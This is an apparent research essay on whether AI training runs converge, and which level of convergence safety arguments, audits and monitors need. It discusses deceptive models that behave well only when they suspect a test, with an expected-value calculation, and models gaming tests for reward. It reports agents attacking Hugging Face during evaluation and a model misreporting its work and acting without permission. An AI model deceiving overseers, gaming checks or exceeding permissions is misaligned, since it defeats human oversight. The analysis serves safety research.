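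Later work found similar regularity. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in seven Pythia models. That is about 2.1 billion tokens (at about 2.1 million per step), close to the earlier estimate. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task shown by a prompt's examples, began to strengthen at around step 16,000 in all seven.

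This is evidence of convergence in mechanism, but only at a coarse level of detail. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by the heads' behavior on repeated random tokens, so they showed that each model has some heads that do this job. This doesn't show that the heads are in the same layer or work the same way inside. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads in the middle layers of small models were often quite different across seeds.

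Apart from the experiments that varied the dataset, Olsson and colleagues trained all their models on the same tokens in the same order. Their results show that the heads form across sizes and architectures, but give little evidence about whether this depends on the order of the data.

Changes to the recipe can shift when induction heads form or prevent them from forming. When Olsson and colleagues altered the attention calculation so that one head could use both a token and the one before it, one-layer models gained the ability and deeper models gained it earlier. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and passage length predict when the heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the first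 predicts the second. The commenter who raised induction heads added that, anecdotally, their timing is very sensitive to how a model encodes token positions.

To conclude that path dependence is low in general, we would need to assume that other features form as reliably as induction heads. Induction heads are an unusually favorable case because names and phrases repeat so often. Copying them lowers the loss on a lot of text, enough to produce a bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues point out that the effect of most interesting abilities, such as arithmetic, would be too small to see on that curve. If two goals lead to equally good performance, learning one rather than the other wouldn't lower the loss at all, so the pressure that makes induction heads form wouldn't favor either one.

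### Similar representations and similar values

Someone could argue from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that if larger models come to represent the world in the same way, they may also come to value the same things.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives a reason to doubt that step. Hubinger's three classes of model share essentially the same picture of the world but differ in what they do with it, so models with the same picture of the world can still have different goals.

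Shared representations could still narrow the range of goals that models might have. A model can't pursue coins if it has no way to represent a coin, so models with similar concepts can at least form similar goals. Shared representations would also make it easier to transfer a method for finding goals from one model to another, if researchers had such a method. But a model's concepts don't determine which of them it acts on. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models' stated preferences become more alike is more relevant to whether goals converge, though it concerns only hypothetical choices.

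### A general factor of path dependence

All four arguments would be stronger if convergence at one level made convergence at the others likely. Hebbar and Hubinger propose something similar in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. Their unproven "general factor" hypothesis is that eight properties, including variation across seeds and whether a fixed rule such as "the simplest wins" predicts the outcome, are correlated across tasks and architectures.

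Even if they are right, the factor would support a weaker conclusion than the four arguments need. Suppose two seeds of recipe X typically differ by 0.01 nats in loss and answer 20% of unfamiliar questions differently, while for recipe Y the figures are 0.05 nats and 40%. Recipe Y varies more in both, as the hypothesis predicts, but even seeds of X disagree on one unfamiliar question in five. To infer convergence in goals from convergence in loss, we would also need to know how much goals usually vary for a given variation in loss.

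One commenter guesses that path dependence is low for loss but higher for representations and behaviors. This is compatible with a general factor, which would mean that recipes that vary more at one level also vary more at another. That could hold even if a typical recipe varies less in loss than in representations and behaviors.

The findings mostly fit the commenter's view. McCoy's sentence models, Le and Cao's digit classifiers and most of the PolyPythias models had similar average accuracy on the usual tests but differed much more in robustness or in their answers to particular inputs.

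The commenter's rule has exceptions in both directions. Three of the eight language models in *Through the Looking Glass* ended with clearly higher loss than the rest, so even loss can vary. But all of McCoy's copies made the same mistake on passive sentences, and induction heads formed across many kinds of model. The rule therefore describes a tendency, and someone who needs to know about a particular behavior still has to compare runs on it.

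Evidence about the general factor is scarcer, because testing it requires comparing recipes at several levels. D'Amour and colleagues found one favorable case, in which runs of their larger image classifier disagreed less on both ordinary and unusual photographs. Bali and colleagues report a case that doesn't fit, in which switching to AdamW made attention heads more alike but hardly changed perplexity. Chang and colleagues found a split within a single level, where the data recipe had the largest effect on how often a model refused but not on which prompts it refused.

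The Pythia models may converge in mechanism at about the time they diverge in behavior. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of different seeds became sharply less alike between about steps 256 and 2,000. The comparison is rough because the timing of the heads comes from eight checkpoints of models of different sizes, and the divergence comes from models that differ only in seed.

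To test this properly, researchers would train several seeds of each of many recipes, measure how much the seeds vary at each level, and check whether variation at one level correlates with variation at the others across recipes. They could do this for the first four levels on small models, but for goals they would first need an agreed measure.

### When harder training leaves fewer solutions

Much of the variation described above arises because several different rules fit the training. The best reply for convergence is that harder and more varied training will leave fewer such rules. Each new kind of example eliminates some of the models that fit the old ones, and with enough of them, the remaining models will be so alike that it no longer matters which one a training run produces.

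For example, models A, B, C and D all pass the original training on red squares and blue circles. If the developer adds a blue square with the label 0, model B fails because it responds to shape. Adding a grey square with the label 0 eliminates model C, which labels anything that isn't blue as 1. Only A and D are left, and they give the same label for every combination of color and shape.

Larger experiments also support the reply. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it. Larger Pythia models, which fit text better, reconverged faster than small ones. Hubinger includes a version of the reply in his own argument, since he assumes that training will eventually be varied enough to correct mistakes like "go right".

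But the reply works only for differences that show up on inputs training can supply. A and D give the same answers through different mechanisms, so no labeled example can separate them. Examples that would separate candidate goals are hard to supply. An honest model and a deceptive one would act differently when a harmful action could succeed and nobody could reverse it. Hubinger counts everything before the first such situation as training and everything after it as deployment, so by that definition training never includes one.

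Developers could try to fake one, as Hubinger recommends. He expects this to catch some early deceptive models, but he thinks smarter models will learn to recognize the trap. He also warns against simply training a model not to fall for it, because making the model slightly more cautious would improve its score as much as changing its goal would, and would require less change to the model.

Harder training could even increase the number of goals an agent can have and still perform well. An agent that wants to make paperclips but can't reason about its situation will neglect its assigned work, so training will change it. Once it understands that performing well will let it make paperclips later, it will score perfectly. Greater understanding therefore makes agents behave more alike in training, even though more goals can produce that behavior.

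The wider range matters less if training strongly favors one kind of goal, but that would be a separate reason for convergence. The reply is most persuasive about behavior on inputs like those in training, and about goals that would affect behavior on those inputs, such as "go right". It gives little reason to expect training to converge on one goal when several would produce the same behavior until training ends.

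### When a model's behavior shapes its training data

The reply also assumes that every run uses the same examples. This is true of ordinary pretraining, where the model's predictions don't affect which text comes next. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so two runs can end up with different training data. The commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post who raised this concern added that language models can acquire a similar feedback loop through techniques that involve their own reasoning text.

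Suppose many training runs of a coding model use the same recipe and start with the same tendencies, including a 0.1% chance per task of trying a trick that fools the tests. Over 1,000 tasks, about 37% of runs will, by chance, never try it. In the other 63%, the trick earns a high reward, so the model uses it more often, which produces more rewarded examples of it. In the runs that never try the trick, training can't reward or punish it, and if honest solutions become more habitual, the chance of trying it later may fall.

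This also complicates the levels themselves, because in reinforcement learning which inputs are on-distribution depends partly on the run. Situations that arise after fooling the tests are familiar to a model that uses the trick but not to one that never tried it. The limit derived earlier, which uses agreement in training to bound disagreement in a new setting, assumes that both models trained on the same mix of inputs.

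Feedback can also make runs more alike. If the chance of trying the trick stayed at 0.1% per task, only about one run in 22,000 would never try it over 10,000 tasks. Enough exploration can lead every run to the same rewarded behavior, including one the developers didn't want. Whether feedback makes runs diverge or converge depends on how often each run tries the alternatives before its habits settle.

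When a listener asked Hubinger about training that a model can influence, he answered that this basically doesn't change the situation. He was discussing whether training favors deceptive models, and his answer may hold for that question, but it doesn't settle whether two runs would acquire the same goals. Runs with different experiences may have faced different pressures on their goals, and even a full record of one run's training wouldn't show what the other learned from.

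## Deciding which level a safety argument needs

A claim that a training recipe is safe is different from a claim that its runs converge. Someone who calls a recipe safe means that a property, such as refusing to help build weapons, holds in the models it produces. Someone who says its runs converge means only that those models are alike. With *S* for the property and *R* for the set of runs, as before, the safety claim has this form:

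If someone draws a model *M* from *R*, the probability that *M* has the property *S* is at least 1 − *η*.

The developer chooses *η*, the share of failing runs it can accept. If a failure could cause serious harm, *η* has to be close to zero, so the claim must cover nearly every run the recipe could plausibly produce.

Training runs can converge without having the property the safety argument needs. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger says that a network trained to separate red squares from blue circles always classifies by color rather than shape. If the developer wanted it to classify by shape, every new seed would repeat the mistake, and anyone who took agreement between runs as a sign of quality would become more confident in the wrong rule.

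Training runs can also share a safety property without converging in the rest of their behavior. Ten chat models might give different answers to a fifth of trivia questions but all refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the differences on trivia don't matter to a claim about nerve agents.

Convergence is most useful for applying the results of one model's audit to another model. Suppose an audited model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the requests in a test set, and a retrained model differs from it in whether the answer is harmful on at most 1% of requests. At worst, every difference is a new harmful answer, so the retrained model's rate could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times what the audit found. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.2% would require the models to differ on no more than 0.1% of requests. The acceptable level of disagreement therefore depends on the safety property,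 and may have to be much smaller than a researcher would choose for other purposes.

A developer needs a claim about *R* when the model doesn't exist yet, for example when a company is deciding whether to start a training run, or when a later run will replace the model that somebody checked. A developer who has one finished model and will never train another doesn't need such a claim.

### Matching safety claims to levels

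| Safety claim | Level it needs | Evidence that would serve | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast of general performance | Loss | Final losses on new text from several runs, at several sizes | Inferring a particular dangerous ability from the average |
| Average reliability in ordinary use | On-distribution behavior | Graded answers to a random sample of real requests | Inferring reliability from equal loss |
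| An audit of one model still holds for a retrained one | Off-distribution behavior, on the audit's inputs and others like them | The same audit on several complete new runs | Comparing only headline scores, or repeating only the last stage of training |
| A monitoring tool built for one run works on another | Mechanism, at the degree of detail the tool uses | The tool's misses and false alarms on the new model | Trusting a good average fit |
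| The model has no hidden aim that shows only when stakes are high | Goals | Evidence about what causes the good behavior | Counting more good behavior as proof |

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of loss, for something close to the first claim. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company favors it, combined with other evaluations, as the basis for shared capability thresholds. Perplexity depends only on the average loss, so it suits a rough ranking of models by general ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

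Perplexities are hard to compare across laboratories partly because laboratories split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a loss of 2 nats on each, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 1 nat on each. Both have a total loss of 200 nats, so they predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are about 7.4 and 2.7.

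The proposal uses perplexity, a measure of loss, to decide when a safety check is due, but the check itself concerns another level, and low perplexity isn't treated as evidence of safety. A company whose model was about to cross a threshold would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

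Evidence of average reliability is easy to gather. If a developer grades 3,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about one request in 1,000. This bound applies only to that model and to requests of the same kind. If the developer replaces the model with one from another training run, it can repeat the test on another 3,000 requests.

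Monitoring can combine tools that need convergence at different levels. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they flag a possible problem, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The classifiers depend on how a particular model represents things, so a new run may need new ones. This is a particular concern for tools that rely on attention heads, because Bali and colleagues found that in deeper layers the heads that vary most between runs also tend to have the most influence. The investigators should carry over more easily because they read actions and text, which any run's model produces, but they could still miss things if the new model's reasoning reveals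 less.

A developer can get examples for testing a transferred classifier by prompting or training a copy of the new model to misbehave. The developer then has to assume that this deliberate misbehavior looks the same inside the network as misbehavior that arises on its own.

### Arguments about hidden aims

Researchers disagree most about the claim that a model has no hidden goal. Hubinger argues that aligned and deceptive models behave alike in training, so a safety argument has to address what causes the behavior. It could rely on a theory of which kind of model training favors or on direct evidence from inside the network.

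The main problem with Hubinger's position is that researchers know least about these causes. He acknowledges that the field doesn't understand the built-in preferences of training very well and calls them "really confusing". The closest thing to a theory of motives, the behavioral selection model, doesn't distinguish between several equally fit motives. A safety argument at the right level that depends on a premise nobody can test may give less assurance than a narrower argument from behavior.

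Advanced models may also have no stable aim to find. Researchers at Anthropic measured how consistent a model's answers were over many attempts at the same problem, and found that errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. They predicted that AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but not the conclusion that organizations should focus on preventing accidents. She points out that the method needs well-defined targets, such as the correct answers to a benchmark, and that organizations use AI in open-ended settings that lack such targets.

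The Anthropic prediction also changes level, from behavior on test questions to goals. A model with a hidden goal might make scattered errors on a difficult mathematics problem even when using its full ability. Those errors would show that the problem was hard for the model, but would not reveal its goal.

Other people hold that off-distribution behavior is enough, as long as the tests cover the situations that matter. If a model acts well in every situation where it could do serious harm, its reasons make no practical difference. On the pattern view of goals, there would be nothing more to learn about its goals. An advantage of this position is that developers can run such tests now.

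A safety argument that relies on behavior runs into difficulty because a deceptive model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose the model would gain *G* by misbehaving in a real situation and lose *L* by misbehaving in a test, and it assigns probability *q* to the situation being real. It expects to gain from misbehaving if *qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*. If *G* is four times *L*, that happens when *q* is above 0.2. The model will then behave well in a staged situation that it thinks has a 10% chance of being real, but misbehave in a real situation that it thinks has a 50% chance of being real.

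Developers can make their tests more convincing or make real situations look more like tests. They can also check how often a model seems to notice that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this and to set thresholds that block further progress. Such tracking only detects recognition that leaves a trace, so a model that suspected a test but kept this out of its reasoning would seem not to have noticed.

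A more practical view is that a developer doesn't need to compare training runs or show that they converge, because it can test the model it intends to release. If one in ten seeds produced a model with a bad behavior and the tests detected it, the developer could discard that model and train another.

But the tests may not resemble the model's later work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so it paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and restored limited access. Testing a finished model also can't prevent harm during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release.

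Which position is right depends largely on how much harm the model could do if it had bad intentions. If it couldn't cause serious harm even by trying, the developer doesn't need to know its aims, and tests of its abilities and ordinary behavior can support the argument. If it could cause serious harm and might recognize a test, more behavioral evidence of the same kind adds little. The developer then needs either evidence about what causes the model's behavior, which hardly exists yet, or barriers that would hold even if the model's aims were bad.

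### Keeping a verdict after retraining

Suppose a developer audits a chat model for two months and finds no serious failures. The developer then retrains the model, changing only the seed, and wants to apply the audit's verdict to the new model. But the new model is a different draw from *R* than the one audited.

If a share *p* of the recipe's runs would fail the audit, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* pass, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

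| Audited runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

By itself, one clean audit therefore provides almost no evidence about the next run. Even after five clean audits, the developer can't rule out that the recipe fails almost half the time.

The 45% upper bound is the highest failure rate that the runs leave reasonably open when nothing else is known, not a forecast that 45% of runs will fail. A developer may know more. Suppose the developer starts out thinking the recipe is equally likely never to fail or to fail in 20% of runs. If the recipe fails 20% of the time, five clean runs have a 33% chance, so after seeing them the developer should give about 75% probability to "never fails" and about 5% to the next run failing.

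That is much better than 45%, but most of the improvement comes from the starting assumption. Anyone who relies on the figure has to defend the 50% given to "never fails" and explain why a failure rate of, say, 5% isn't also possible. A general belief in path independence usually enters the argument here, often unstated.

The calculation also assumes that the audit catches every bad model. If it catches only half of them, five clean audits are consistent with a failure rate of up to 90%, and 59 clean audits with a rate of up to about 10%. If the failure is a hidden aim and the models that have it pass every audit, no number of clean audits is evidence that the aim is absent. Auditing more runs helps only with flaws the audit can detect, such as a tendency to give dangerous instructions.

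A developer can learn more from a few runs by recording a score for each instead of a pass or fail. Suppose five runs refuse 95% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If refusal rates across runs follow a normal distribution, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of runs refuse more than about 90.8% of harmful requests, which is 4.2 standard deviations below the average. The multiplier is so large because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

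The range implied by a standard deviation from five runs depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If most runs cluster together and a few fail badly, like the two outliers among the ten largest PolyPythias models, all five runs could easily come from the main cluster. The standard deviation would then be small, and the failures would fall far outside the implied range.

Doing many complete training runs is too expensive at the model sizes that matter. Even 59 pretraining runs of the modest size that Tice and colleagues used would take about 1.2 million GPU-hours. The largest commercial models need far more compute, and their developers rarely repeat a run.

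The developer in this example can reuse its audit methods on the new model but shouldn't assume the old verdict still holds. It can run every stored test in a few days, whereas the original audit took two months. It should also search for new failures, because a retrained model that passes all the old tests may be weak somewhere else. Chang and colleagues found that the attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds, compared with 67% of pairs where only the seed of the later training differed.

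### Cheaper stand-ins for complete runs

The cheapest option is to repeat only the last stages of training, from the same pretrained model each time. This assumes that pretraining doesn't affect the property, or that the developer will never pretrain again. The second assumption is sometimes realistic. According to reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 but hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs. For those runs, *R* contains only one pretraining run, so repeating the later stages is the right experiment.

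A developer could also copy a partly trained model and finish training each copy with a different data order. Kwok and colleagues found that late changes alter the outcome less than early ones, so copies made late in training will look more alike than separate complete runs would. The method assumes that nothing important to the safety property was decided before the model was copied.

Training many small models lets researchers vary everything, including pretraining. If training a small model costs a hundredth as much as training the full one, 59 small runs cost less than one full run. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it held its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess models' behavior and gather more evidence of alignment.

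Using small runs to judge a large one assumes that the flaw is about as common at both sizes. That is plausible for some habits of answering, and Chang and colleagues saw similar differences between pretraining runs at 150 million parameters and at one billion. It is much less plausible for a hidden aim, because a small model may not understand its situation well enough to hide anything. Finding no deceptive plan in fifty-nine small models would be reassuring only if the large model could not form one either.

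Most developers also have a history of earlier models. OpenAI's September guidelines, as Mowshowitz outlines them, include analyzing prior runs. But successive models usually come from different recipes, and a verdict on one may not hold for the next. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. This decline isn't evidence about the effect of changing only the seed, since other things probably changed too.

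Combining the stand-ins leaves fewer gaps than relying on one. Small complete runs test whether pretraining accidents matter, and repeated late stages on the full-sized model test whether later accidents matter at scale. If results vary little in both, pretraining accidents might still matter only in large models. Nobody can rule that out without repeating a large pretraining run, but assuming it is false is a narrower assumption than assuming that training converges.

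### What developers now offer as evidence

Developers increasingly present safety arguments as safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition fits a finished system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development, including training and fine-tuning. A safety case for training has to cover models that don't exist yet, so it needs a claim about *R* that a case for one finished model doesn't.

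Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed goals directly. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, describes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The policy's third version, from 2026, includes reports every three to six months on overall risk, with threat models, evidence and mitigations. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that outsiders mostly have to trust the company because it can change the plan at any time.

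In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This complexity also limits what earlier runs can show about a more capable model, which comes from a different set of runs. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

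The guidelines ask for evidence of three kinds:

- For alignment, developers should remove flawed training tasks that reward cheating, measure behavior with tests that include worst-case stress tests, and check for models that recognize tests.
- For containment, they should harden the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in which models train, and attack those sandboxes themselves to find gaps.
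- For monitoring, they should run live systems that catch known kinds of misaligned action and automatically pause a run if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

The alignment evidence supports claims about off-distribution behavior at best. Cleaning up the training tasks changes which motives do well in training, but it can't separate motives that do equally well on the cleaned-up tasks. The evidence about containment and monitoring is mostly about the model's surroundings, and could support a safety argument that includes no claims about the model's goals.

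OpenAI's procedures also allow for the safety argument being wrong. Bu Shuqing writes in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another team member must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers should use targeted ablation or resampling experiments to look for the cause in the training dynamics. Ablation means removing one ingredient and checking whether the result changes. These experiments are the closest thing in the guidelines to a direct test of path dependence, although they take place after something has gone wrong.

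By November, OpenAI was explicit that its case for training did not depend on the models' goals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training the company relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system.

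This argument avoids a claim about goals but needs one about ability, that no run will produce a model able to get past the barriers. Convergence in general performance supports that claim by making it less likely that a run turns out far more capable than expected and defeats barriers that earlier models failed to breach. Tests with current models are good evidence about the next one only if it isn't much better at breaking out. OpenAI adds that alignment becomes more important as models gain wider access, so the argument it uses for training gets weaker as a model approaches release.

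Outside assessors now examine some of the same claims. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on November 16. Goodfire will analyze the internals of models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, which provides evidence about mechanism. Apollo Research will place a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims about subversion, or covert work against the developers' intentions. The levels in the table are this report's interpretation of Apollo's claims.

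| Claim that Apollo will assess | Level of the evidence | What would still be open |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | The recipe itself, and so which motives are fit | Whether a model with a hidden aim would be equally fit |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Off-distribution behavior | Whether the model recognized the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Behavior in the situations that have come up | What they would do with more access |
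| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Mechanism, or written reasoning | Whether this stays true after further training |

The claims make a stronger case together than any of them does alone. If subversive reasoning would be detectable, then not finding it in tests and internal use is evidence about the model's aims as well as its behavior. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth claim, which is also the most likely to change between training runs because it depends on how a particular model reasons.

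How developers count incidents also affects which level their evidence is about. Mowshowitz would count an attempt at misaligned action as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Attempts are evidence about the model, whereas a log of successful breaches mostly measures the safeguards. Two runs with no breaches could differ greatly in how often the model attempted one.

In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed the company's methods as fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Each method examines particular models, as does Apollo's assessment, which starts from selected models and training checkpoints. If OpenAI retrained one of those models from scratch, it would need new evidence for the last three of Apollo's four claims. Evidence for the first could carry over if the data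 and rewards stayed the same, though less reliably in reinforcement learning, where each run partly shapes its own training data.
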